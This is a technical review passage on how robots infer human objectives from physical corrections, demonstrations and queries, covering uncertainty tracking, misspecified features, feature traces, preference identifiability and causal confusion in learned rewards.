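Both rules leave the robot with one set of weights and no record of how well the evidence supports each weight. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a laptop near a table the robot could cross. When a person pushes the arm away from the laptop, the arm also moves away from the table. A robot that keeps only its best guess will start avoiding both, although the person may not mind it crossing the table.

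Losey and O'Malley replace the fixed learning rate with a gain from a Kalman filter, which can also divide a movement error between body and world. The gain depends on how uncertain the robot is about each weight, how noisy the corrections are, and how strongly the features of the best path respond to each weight.

The one-feature robot had no time to calculate how the best path changes with each weight. Losey and O'Malley can include this calculation because their robot learns between attempts. The robot shows the person a complete path, receives a correction, updates its weights and moves on to another scene.

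Tracking uncertainty doesn't make an ambiguous push any clearer. If the push moves the arm away from the laptop and the table by equal amounts, and the robot knew equally little about both, it will still be equally unsure about both. But it can now act on that uncertainty. Once people have stopped correcting it, the robot can consider its best guess along with versions that are one standard deviation away in each direction, and plan for the version in which even the best path turns out worst. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a robot that is unsure about the table then avoids crossing it. (It can also look for scenes where a correction would tell it more.)

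Losey and O'Malley tested the method only on simulated people, in 48 scenes with different starting points and positions for the laptop and table. The simulated person broke the filter's assumptions by moving only the point of each path that was furthest from where it should have been. The filter still learned faster and with less regret than the all-features rule with a fixed learning rate. They didn't compare it with the one-feature rule.

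### Pushes that only make sense together

All the methods so far interpret each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) studies a task where this fails badly. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table. The person wants the arms to move the bag to the other side without squeezing or stretching it, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push therefore has to squeeze or stretch the bag a little, and the next push, on the other arm, restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation learns that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

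Li and colleagues' robot still bends its path after every push, but it scores all the pushes together. For each candidate objective, it adds up how good the successive paths are, giving older ones less weight, and subtracts the person's effort. It then compares the total with the highest score possible under that objective with the same number of pushes. Even someone who cares a great deal about the bag can't avoid distorting it briefly, so the distortion hardly counts against an objective that values the bag highly.

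Finding the highest possible score is slow because the robot has to search over both when to push and how. Li and colleagues compute these scores in advance for each candidate objective and store them, so the robot can interpret real pushes as they happen.

Nine people corrected the arms in five trials each. The robot had to pick the right objective from three candidates, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

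| How the robot read the pushes | Right objective |
|---|---|
| As a connected sequence | 82% |
| Only the final path | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

Treating the pushes as independent, as the original derivation does, was no better than guessing. However, Li and colleagues chose a task in which no single push could express what the person wanted. In a simpler simulation where people steered one robot, using the final path worked about as well as using the sequence. Choosing among three prepared objectives is also much easier than finding the right weights from scratch.

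### Learning rules trained on imperfect teachers

The one-feature rule protects against clumsy pushes by assuming that people mean to change one feature at a time. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) replaces this assumption with a prediction of what people are likely to want. For example, a designer might expect people either to want a cup kept away from a water pitcher or not to care about the pitcher. A robot given this prediction can interpret a sloppy push as an attempt to teach one of these two objectives rather than something in between.

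The method keeps the original update, $g$, and adds a correction, $\hat g$, which comes from a neural network. Before the robot meets anyone, the designer simulates many people with plausible preferences and imprecise pushes. The network learns to adjust each update so that it brings the weights closer to those the simulated person had in mind:

$$\lVert w_{\text{true}} - (w + a(g + \hat g)) \rVert < \lVert w_{\text{true}} - w \rVert$$

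Here $g$ is the direction in which the original rule would move the weights. When this holds, the robot has, on balance, learned something true from the push, even if some individual weights moved the wrong way. Mehta and colleagues also limit the correction to the size of the original update, so it can cancel a step but never reverse it. This gives the person some protection against a bad prediction.

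In a study with 12 people and three tasks, the robot had been trained to expect the objectives of two tasks but not the third. Across all three tasks, people spent significantly less time correcting it than correcting a one-feature robot, and its final path had significantly less regret. With the one-feature robot, some people gave up after a few corrections, and others kept correcting for a long time without much success.

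Mehta and colleagues also simulated people whose preferences fell outside the range the designer had expected. For these people, the method did not differ significantly from either of the older rules, all-features or one-feature. This is about what one would expect, because the extra information comes from the designer, not the push, and helps only people whose wishes the designer anticipated. Making the method's correction stronger would carry more risk. Mehta and colleagues warn that without a limit, it could prevent people from teaching the robot anything the designer hadn't expected.

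### What the timing of a correction adds

The timing of a correction is also evidence of what the person meant to change. Suppose the arm tilts the cup slightly from the start, and the person watches for three seconds and pushes only when the arm nears the laptop. The tilt was already there before the push, so it probably wasn't the reason for it. The rules above don't use timing because they compare only the pushed path with the planned one.

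*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) presents the idea that the timing of a correction is informative, and Wang and Fitzgerald developed it further. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They turned each correction into a set of comparisons between better and worse behaviour, then trained a small neural network to give the better behaviour a higher value.

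Some of the comparisons assume that the path after the person stepped in should be better than what the robot was about to do, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. Others cover the robot's behaviour before the correction, and assume either that it looked steadily worse until the person intervened or that it improved up to some point and then got worse.

Wang and Fitzgerald couldn't observe what people truly valued, so they tested the networks on two related tasks. The first was to infer where the person wanted the object to go. They scored this by how far the model's probabilities were from a target centred on the true location, with zero as a perfect match. The second was to predict how long the person would wait before stepping in. The table gives average results from their preliminary runs, and lower is better in both columns.

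| Comparisons used for training | Inferring the goal | Predicting the intervention (error in seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path better as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 |
| Corrected path better point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 |
| Steady decline before the correction | 0.159 | 0.94 |
| Rise and then decline before the correction | 0.239 | 1.11 |

The way people corrected the robot best predicted where they wanted the object, and the timing of their corrections best predicted when they would correct it again. The behaviour before the correction was also surprisingly informative about the goal, more so than comparing the whole corrected path with the whole planned path, as the original push rule does.

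Wang and Fitzgerald then trained one network on the point-by-point comparisons and another on the steady decline, and combined them. The combination did well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections weren't in the training data. But it wasn't significantly better at either task than the steady-decline network alone, so the evidence that a robot needs both networks is fairly weak.

A weighted sum of the same features did much worse than a neural network. With point-by-point comparisons, the weighted sum scored 1.574 on inferring the goal, while the neural network scored 0.073 (lower is better). The seven features described the arm's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal, so weighted sums may still work for preferences about laptops and coffee. But the result suggests that some of the difficulty in interpreting corrections could come from the form of the objective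 as well as the choice of feature.

The experiment also involved inferring a location rather than which feature a correction was about, and no robot has yet used the learned values to choose its movements. The timing of a correction is also ambiguous, because a person's decision to step in can depend on the robot's past performance as well as on what it is doing now.

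## What if none of the learner's known features explains the correction?

Suppose the arm carrying the coffee has only two features, height above the table and path length. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, which makes the path slightly higher (+0.1) and longer (+0.3). Neither feature measures distance from the laptop, so any change the robot makes to its weights is wrong.

The rules for learning from pushes still change the weights. If the weights start at 0.2 for height and 0.5 for length, two such pushes make the robot prefer long paths under either the all-features or the one-feature rule, as in the earlier examples. The arm then takes the detour, so the person stops pushing and the robot keeps the wrong preference.

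Keeping track of uncertainty doesn't solve this problem. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* points out that a robot with a probability for every set of weights is still estimating which set is right, even though none of them is.

### Measuring wasted effort

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* proposes a way for the robot to notice the problem by assuming that people don't waste effort. Someone who wants the cup higher will lift it. If someone pushes it mostly sideways and it rises a little, they probably weren't trying to correct its height.

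The method adds a number $\beta$ to the usual model of the person:

$$P(u \mid w, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,(w \cdot F_{\text{pushed}} + \lambda \lVert u \rVert^2)}$$

Here $u$ is the push and $\lVert u \rVert^2$ measures its effort. If $\beta$ is large, the person nearly always chooses the best push for their objective, and if it is zero, they push at random. Earlier methods fix $\beta$ in advance, but this one estimates it from each push and treats it as the robot's *confidence* that its features can explain the push.

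Estimating $\beta$ and the weights together would take too long on a moving arm. The researchers therefore assume that the person first decides what feature values they want and then looks for an easy push that produces them. All the pushes that produce the same feature values have the same $w \cdot F$, so the weights drop out and only the effort matters. If $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have produced those values, and $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, the log-probability of the actual push is, up to a constant,

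$$-\beta\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right) + \frac{k}{2}\log \beta$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives the estimate:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

People often disturb several features by accident, so the robot calculates a separate $\hat\beta$ for each feature. The table shows the formula's results for two pushes on a straight path, with $k = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$. These results assume that a push at right angles to the path lengthens it by the same amount in any direction, and that a push along the path doesn't lengthen it.

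| Push in newtons (along the path, sideways, up) | Confidence that it was about height | Confidence that it was about path length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 8, 2), away from the laptop | 0.02 | 1.5 |
| (1, 1, 8), lifting the cup | 0.75 | 1.5 |

For the first push, the effort is 1 + 64 + 4 = 69. Lifting the cup with 2 newtons would have raised it just as much for an effort of 4, so confidence in height is 3/(2 × 65), or about 0.02. The robot can ignore the change in height.

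Path length is harder to handle. Pushing an arm sideways is an efficient way to lengthen its path, so the robot is confident that the correction is about path length even though the person never meant to change it. Fixing the weight on path length, as Losey and colleagues did in their simulations, would avoid this mistake, but any known feature that changes along with the missing one can cause the same problem.

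The robot then turns its confidence into a probability $p$ that a known feature explains the push, and scales the usual update by it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - a\,p\,(F_{\text{pushed}} - F_{\text{planned}})$$

If $p$ is 1, this is the original rule, and if $p$ is 0, nothing changes. To learn what values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, the researchers named a feature and had 12 people make single pushes to correct it. They then calculated what $\hat\beta$ would have been for robots with and without that feature. It was significantly higher for the robots that had it (p-value = 0.0017). The method depends on this calibration, which requires pushes whose purpose the designers already know.

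### What the robot gains by learning less

In the main experiment, 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature only some of the time. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated its confidence had significantly less regret than one that learned from every push (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, there was no significant difference, so estimating confidence apparently did little harm.

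Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't think it understood or completed the task any better. That makes sense, because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle can't learn to hold the cup upright, and the method only keeps it from getting worse at other things.

In another test, using full demonstrations, 12 people were asked to guide the arm past a laptop while keeping the coffee away from their own bodies. The robot had no feature for distance from a person. From one starting position, its confidence was appropriately low. From another, some of the paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, so its confidence that the laptop mattered was high, which repeated the path-length mistake in real data.

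Low confidence can be misleading too. In another test, people demonstrated keeping the cup close to the table. The robot measured this by adding up the cup's distance from the table at every point on the path, so the ideal path dropped straight to the table and stayed there. But most people lowered the cup gradually, and the robot often couldn't tell from a single demonstration what they wanted. It had the right feature but defined it in a way that didn't match how people think about carrying a cup. The robot did find the right weights from all 12 demonstrations together.

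### A clumsy push and a missing feature can look the same

The formula measures only how much effort a push wasted relative to the robot's features. Someone who tries to lift the cup and slips might push with exactly the forces in the first row of the table. The robot's confidence in height would again be 0.02, even though the person cared about height. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people push. People can tell their own motor noise from outside disturbances partly because they have access to their own motor commands, but a robot can't observe the command behind someone else's push.

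Confusing a clumsy push with a missing feature does little harm if the robot only responds by learning less, which is reasonable in both cases. The confusion matters more if the robot does something further, because it should ask the person about a missing feature but be patient after a clumsy push.

Misunderstandings are harder to detect when the robot has many more features, or a neural network in place of a feature list. With enough flexibility, the robot can find an objective that fits almost any single push, so it will rarely notice that it has misunderstood. The researchers expect that only larger and more varied data can then reveal the problem, because a wrong objective is less likely to fit all of it.

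### Teaching the feature separately

A robot that detects a missing feature can ask the person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot requests feature traces whenever its confidence that its known features explain the correction falls below a threshold. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person gives several traces in different directions and from different heights, ending each one when the distance feels comfortable.

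The person never has to put a number on closeness. The robot only assumes that the feature gets weaker along each trace, so that any earlier state $s$ should have a higher value than any later state $s'$. It trains a small neural network $\phi$ to predict this order:

$$P(s \text{ has more of the feature than } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

A trace with 31 recorded states contains 465 such pairs, so ten traces provide 4,650 comparisons from a few minutes of moving the arm. Training also pushes the network to give all the starting states one value and all the end states another. Without this, the feature could decrease along every trace but run from 10 to 8 on one and from 3 to 0 on another.

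The robot adds the new feature to its objective with a weight of zero, then returns to the push it couldn't explain. In the coffee example, the push reduced closeness to the laptop by 0.6, more than it changed any other feature. With a learning rate of 1 and the one-feature rule, the weight on closeness becomes 0.6, and the weights on height and length stay at 0.2 and 0.5. When the laptop is under the straight path, the detour now scores better by 0.19. On an empty table, the straight path still scores better by 0.17, as it did before anyone pushed.

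The researchers taught a real robot arm six features this way. Distance from the table and distance from a laptop needed only about four traces each. The arm learned roughly the right shape for the hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, but not the detail.

These results are less impressive because the researchers had to know in advance whether the missing feature involved positions or orientation, which is part of what the robot was supposed to learn. The network learned poorly when it received both the positions of things and the orientation of the gripper, because it picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers trained each feature on only one of the two.

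### Feature traces against learning everything at once

The main alternative is deep *inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from behaviour, and the deep version trains a neural network to calculate the reward directly from raw measurements, such as the positions of the robot's joints. The network has to learn which features matter and how much at the same time, usually from full demonstrations of the task.

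The 2020 experiments covered robots that were missing one feature. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, added robots that started with no features. In both cases they compared the learned reward with the true one across 10,000 positions of the arm, many far from anything the person had shown.

| What the robot had to learn | Who taught the features | Feature traces compared with deep inverse reinforcement learning |
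|---|---|---|
| One missing feature | Experts, on the real arm | More accurate with any amount of data |
| One missing feature | Novices, in a simulator | More accurate |
| The whole objective | Experts, on the real arm | More accurate overall, with similar behaviour on the simplest task |
| The whole objective | Novices, in a simulator | No significant difference |

To make this comparison fair, the researchers chose varied demonstrations for the deep method and gave it more recorded states than the robot that learned from traces. In the novice conditions, the deep method still had expert demonstrations on the real arm, while 12 novices dragged a simulated arm with a mouse because of the pandemic. Bobu and colleagues think this difference explains the last row. That is plausible, but errors in several features could also add up when a robot has to combine them, and we can't distinguish the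 two explanations from this experiment.

The larger gap between these experiments and ordinary use is that the researchers told the novices what to teach. Someone who has just shoved a robot arm may only know that they disliked what it was doing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort. A clumsy push can also lower the robot's confidence, and it will then ask someone to teach a feature it already has.

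Ngui and colleagues extend feature traces to cases where the person moves the objects instead of the arm. Other work from 2026 addresses a related problem, where the robot has the right feature but the person's teaching gives little information about it. Merker and colleagues detect this from how much a feature varies across demonstrations. The robot then states in words which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations that address them. In simulation and with a real arm, this recovered the objective significantly better than random requests did. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to adjust the robot's beliefs before it asks anything, and to direct the person's attention when they choose between options. Neither method helps with a feature that the robot can't measure.

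### When the person misjudges the machine

The learner may also be missing a fact about the person. Suppose the robot's arm moves 1 cm for every newton of force, but someone believes it moves 2 cm. They want the cup 10 cm further from the laptop, so they push with 5 newtons, and the cup moves 5 cm. A robot that assumes people know how it works will conclude that they wanted the cup only 5 cm further away.

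*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for this kind of error. The method assumes that people choose actions that would be good if their beliefs about the world were right, and it estimates those beliefs from tasks with known goals. If the robot asks the person to move the cup to a mark 10 cm away and they push with 5 newtons, it can infer that they expect the cup to move 2 cm per newton. It can then interpret their other pushes correctly.

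A single practice task generally isn't enough. If every task has the same goal, the learner can explain anything the person does by assuming the person believes every action leads straight to that goal. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, and sometimes also assume the person's beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. According to the method, their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game. A computer assistant then calculated where each action would have taken the spacecraft in that slower version, and chose the action that would come closest to taking it there in the actual game.

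With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence that it described what people believed, because a slower game would also help someone who understood the physics but couldn't react quickly enough. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less thought.

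The known goals mattered. In a simulated navigation task, a method that learned the person's goals and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than one that learned the beliefs first.

### Finding out what a failure depended on

Sometimes the person understands the goal but doesn't know why the robot failed. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu et al., 2023) gives the example of a home robot that crashes when its owner asks for a mug. The mug is glass, and the robot had handled only ceramic and metal mugs in the factory. The owner might just as easily blame the coffee table or the mug's position.

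Their system first asks the owner for one demonstration of fetching the mug. It then changes one or more properties of the scene in software, such as the mug's material, and checks what the robot would have done in each version. It looks for the fewest changes that would make the robot act as the owner did. If the robot would have succeeded with a ceramic mug, the system shows the owner both versions and asks whether the material should matter.

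If the answer is no, the system copies the demonstration into scenes with mugs of every material it knows and retrains the robot on those scenes. If the answer is yes, perhaps because the owner thinks of the glass object as a cup and not a mug, it trains only on the original demonstration.

This division of labour is sensible because the software can find out by experiment what the robot's behaviour depends on, but only the owner knows whether it should depend on that. A learner that didn't consult the owner might mistake a gap in its training for the owner's preference, or the reverse.

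In three simulated environments, the feedback helped people identify irrelevant properties more accurately, and the robots needed fewer demonstrations. However, the system needs a list of properties that could matter and software that can edit them realistically. Peng and colleagues say the list needn't be complete, but the search can't find a cause that isn't on it. The search is also exhaustive, and the number of possibilities grows quickly. In one environment with 29 shapes and 81 colours, a single object has 108 possible changes to one property, while two objects together have about 5.5 million possible combinations of shape and colour.

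### Can behaviour ever separate goals from mistakes?

Reddy and colleagues needed known goals, and Peng and colleagues needed a person's answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner always needs something beyond the person's behavior. Even if it knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, it could not determine their goals without further assumptions about how people turn goals into actions.

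They call whatever turns a person's goals into actions a *planner*. It includes the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the behaviour that the goals and the planner produce together. Suppose a person's complete behaviour fits on two lines:

- If the coffee is close to the laptop, push it away.
- If the coffee is far from the laptop, leave it alone.

At least four explanations fit this behaviour exactly. The last column shows what would happen if a capable robot adopted the inferred goal.

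| The person's goal | The person's planner | What the robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| Keep coffee away from the laptop | Does what serves the goal best | Keep coffee away from the laptop |
| Keep coffee close to the laptop | Does what serves the goal worst | Carry coffee over the laptop |
| None | Follows the two lines whatever the goal is | Anything at all |
| Follow the two lines | Does what scores best at that moment | Copy the person, mistakes included |

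The ambiguity between weights in the original coffee example disappears once somebody moves the laptop and the person pushes again. The ambiguity here remains, because all four explanations make the same predictions in every scene. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any goal is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is almost trivial, because a planner can produce the behaviour regardless of the goal.

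Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the second, third or fourth explanation in the table, even though the second looks perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. Any such program contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The third and fourth explanations are barely longer than that description, so they are among the simplest possible. The second only adds two minus signs to the first, one for the goal and one for the planner, so it is about as simple as the first.

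Small differences in length could still matter. A common way to favour simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so being ten bits shorter multiplies the odds in an explanation's favour by about 1,000. But we have no reason to expect the right explanation to be the shorter one, because which one is shorter can depend on the choice of programming language.

Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is weaker where it claims that simplicity favours the wrong answers, rather than just failing to exclude them. This claim also requires the true explanation to be complicated, which they argue for but don't prove. Their reasons are that people's biases vary in ways that take a lot of information to describe, and that people disagree about which choices are irrational. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the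 true explanation is a single symbol.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions beyond simplicity, and a learner could use these too. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and nobody can infer them from the behaviour itself.

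Robots that learn from pushes assume that people push towards paths they prefer, which rules out someone who perversely pushes towards paths they dislike. But they also treat every mistake as random noise, and many of people's mistakes are systematic. A robot that expects only noise will take a repeated mistake for a preference.

Reddy and colleagues' method is a partial answer, because the learner can infer something about the planner from tasks with known goals. If someone reliably puts the cup on the mark when asked to, they probably don't work against their own goals. Preferring simpler explanations is more useful here, because it takes longer to describe a person who pursues known goals and sabotages unknown ones than a person who does the same thing throughout. But the learner still has to assume that the person was really trying to reach the mark and that they approach other tasks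 in the same way.

Answering a question is also behaviour, so someone who always worked against their own goals could answer wrongly too. Peng and colleagues' system has to assume that the owner answers honestly and knows whether the mug's material matters.

These assumptions seem fairly safe for an adult protecting a laptop from coffee. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that inverse reinforcement learning can work well on many well-specified problems, and their argument matters most where people are often wrong about what will serve their goals. Corrections also have a practical advantage over prerecorded demonstrations. The person who thinks the arm moves 2 cm per newton will see that the cup moved only half as far as they wanted, and can push again.

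## What kind of feedback would settle which feature was meant?

Pushing again helps only if the new push separates explanations that the old one left tied. Suppose a bowl stands right beside the laptop and the robot measures closeness to each. Any push that reduces closeness to one by 0.6 also reduces closeness to the other by 0.6, so the cost changes by

$$-0.6\,w_{\text{laptop}} - 0.6\,w_{\text{bowl}} = -0.6\,(w_{\text{laptop}} + w_{\text{bowl}})$$

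The robot could learn the sum of the two weights very precisely from a thousand such pushes, but never how the sum is divided between the laptop and the bowl. If the sum is 1, the person may care only about the laptop (1, 0), care only about the bowl (0, 1), or strongly want the cup away from the laptop but near the bowl (3, −2).

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) states the same principle for the comparisons that developers use to train language models. No amount of data can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated factors, and strongly correlated factors take a lot of data to separate. In ordinary linear regression, the data needed to estimate either weight to a given precision is proportional to $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 therefore requires about 5 times as much data as uncorrelated features do,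 and a correlation of 0.99 requires about 50 times as much.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with answers scored for truthfulness and for following instructions. They used a formula that counted both scores to label the better answer in each pair, and trained a reward model to predict these labels from the text. They varied how strongly the two scores were correlated in training, then tested the model on answers where one score tended to be high when the other was low. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on these answers fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would give 50%. On new answers that resembled the training data, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test would hardly have revealed the problem. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

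### Right answers for the wrong reason

*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on something that merely accompanies what matters. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) were the first to study this systematically in learned rewards, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements, using a known objective to decide each comparison. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

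| Task | Test comparisons the learned reward got right | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly every spoon in the training data approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon backwards almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward moving it backwards, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The learned reward scored this behaviour higher than successful feeding, so training had worked as intended.

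Removing irrelevant measurements from the network's input helped with reaching but not with feeding. In feeding, the spoon's position relative to the mouth is relevant, and the network had only learned its effect incorrectly.

In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tested whether feedback on the robot's mistakes, where the explanations disagree, would fix the problem. They added comparisons involving the robot's latest behaviour, retrained both the reward and the robot, and repeated this 50 times, but performance stayed poor. Informative examples may therefore not be enough if the learner has already settled on the wrong feature, although we don't know why this experiment failed.

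Later work calls the problem *reward confusion*. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions a related example from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so a player trained there can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. Moving the coin would separate the two goals.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A push on the arm changes several features at once, so Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's motion fixed. The robot replays the same path while the person edits the scene until the path becomes acceptable. They do this in extended reality, with a virtual robot and virtual objects, so the person can safely put the arm somewhere dangerous or swap a full cup for an empty one.

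In the coffee example, suppose the person slides the laptop out from under the straight path. Closeness to the laptop falls by 0.6, and height and path length don't change:

$$-0.6\,w_1 + 0\,w_2 + 0\,w_3 < 0$$

The weight on closeness to the laptop must therefore be positive. This rules out the explanation that the person only wanted the cup higher, which the push on the arm could not rule out. But it doesn't show how much the person minds a longer path, since the path never got longer. Ngui and colleagues suggest that people could stop editing exactly where the path becomes acceptable, which would show how much the preference matters relative to other considerations, but they haven't tested this yet.

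In their test with a harmless cup beside the laptop, arm movements taught no model which object to avoid. When the researchers moved the laptop instead and left the cup where it was, the results depended on the model:

| Model | What it works from | What it learned from moving the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| The original feature-trace network | The arm's state and the objects' positions | Did not connect the feature with the laptop |
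| Relational model | The gripper's position relative to each object, and the object's type and properties | An area close to the correct one |
| Two graph models | A network linking the gripper, the objects and their corners | Too wide an area |

The relational model works well here because it takes only relative positions as input. Moving the laptop 10 cm to the left changes that input in the same way as moving the gripper 10 cm to the right, so the model can learn the same thing from either.

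Moving a laptop changes its distance from the gripper, the cup and the edge of the table. The edit shows which object mattered, but not which of these relationships did. The relational model's designers ruled out some wrong answers in advance by limiting it to relationships with the gripper. The graph models can also use relationships between objects, which Ngui and colleagues think makes them less reliable.

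The freedom was useful in another test, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. After training on arm movements with open and closed cups, the graph models had almost no error for the closed cup.

The evidence for scene edits is still limited. The researchers made all the traces themselves, trained each model with five random seeds and left a user study to future work. Ordinary people might edit less neatly. If someone moves the laptop and the cup out of the way together, it is again unclear which of the two the correction was about.

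The same approach is possible with text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) analyses training on pairs of answers in which one quality that matters is made better or worse while the others stay fixed. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend such deliberate changes over collecting whatever comparisons users happen to provide.

### Asking for another demonstration

A robot can also ask the person to demonstrate something specific. Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, treats a feature that varies a lot between demonstrations as one the person may have neglected.

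Their model gives each feature its own attention level, $\beta_i$:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto e^{\sum_i \beta_i w_i F_i}$$

Here the weights describe a reward, so higher is better. When $\beta_i$ is zero, $w_i$ drops out of the formula.

How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and record how much each group varies. Suppose distances from the laptop follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm for attentive demonstrators and 10 cm for inattentive ones. Ten demonstrations with a standard deviation of 10 cm are then about 1,400 times as probable from an inattentive person as from an attentive one. If the standard deviation is 7 cm, they are only about 1.5 times as probable.

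The robot compares every combination of features the person might have neglected and picks the most probable. It then says, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that focus on that distance. When it learns from these, it gives the named feature a high $\beta$ and the others a low one. For the original demonstrations, it does the reverse.

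In simulation, the method beat random requests for each of four features. Asking about height above the table could help less, because simulated people who attended only to the other three features already produced good paths. The simulated people were ideal respondents, since they attended to exactly what the robot asked about.

The user study had 12 participants and used a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, participants either got no guidance, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or were told which feature it was uncertain about. The named feature was always the right one, so the study tested the effect of naming it, not whether the robot could identify it on its own.

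| Guidance | Change in normalised reward |
|---|---|
| None | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot's plan | −0.016 |
| Hearing the feature's name | +0.021 |
| Hearing the feature's name, but with all features weighted equally | −0.017 |

The last row suggests the demonstrations themselves weren't much better. When the researchers applied the special weighting to all three kinds of guidance, the differences were no longer significant. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using information about what the person was attending to, which let the robot ignore the rest of what they did. This was necessary because people became less careful about the features the robot hadn't named.

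People also interpreted the request in opposite ways, because naming the right feature didn't specify which of its values were good. Some took the robot's uncertainty about distance to the laptop as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved the arm closer than they had without guidance. Others kept the arm as far away as they could.

The method also doesn't involve asking people whether the feature matters to them. In the simulations with extra objects, a language model first removed features that a typical person wouldn't care about, such as distance to a bowl, so someone who did care about the bowl would never be asked about it. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people whether an uncertain feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

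### Asking which feature mattered

Asking the person directly may be quicker. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) had a robot show people two ways of driving a car and ask which they preferred and which feature was most responsible for that preference. They assume that people usually name the feature that contributed most to the difference. A feature's contribution is its weight times how much it differs between the two drives.

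The table applies this to the detour around the laptop, using the absolute size of each contribution and assuming a moderately reliable person ($\beta = 10$).

| Weights (laptop, height, length) | Contributions to the difference | Probability of answering "the laptop" |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.3, 0, 0 | 91% |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.6, 0, 0.3 | 95% |
| (0, −3, 0) | 0, 0.3, 0 | 5% |

The push was equally probable under all three explanations. If the person answers "the laptop", the third becomes much less likely, but the answer hardly helps distinguish the first two. To find out whether a longer path matters, the robot would need another comparison in which the answer depends on path length, such as a scene with the laptop off to one side.

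Basu and colleagues choose each question by how many candidate objectives they expect the answer to eliminate. In simulations with seven driving features, asking about features as well as preferences led to the right weights faster. Participants in a user study preferred the driving that the car learned this way and found it better to train.

A small pilot also suggested that people chose more consistently when they had to name a feature. If two options' true scores differ by 0.5, the fitted reliability values imply that people would choose the better one 69% of the time without the extra question and 94% with it. Most participants thought the question helped them compare. But the method also picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which would make any comparison easier.

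People don't always know which feature they meant. Basu and colleagues let them say so, and assume they will when all the features contributed about equally. The robot can then avoid questions that people probably can't answer. Someone may also be unable to answer because the true reason isn't on the robot's list, but Basu and colleagues' model doesn't account for this.

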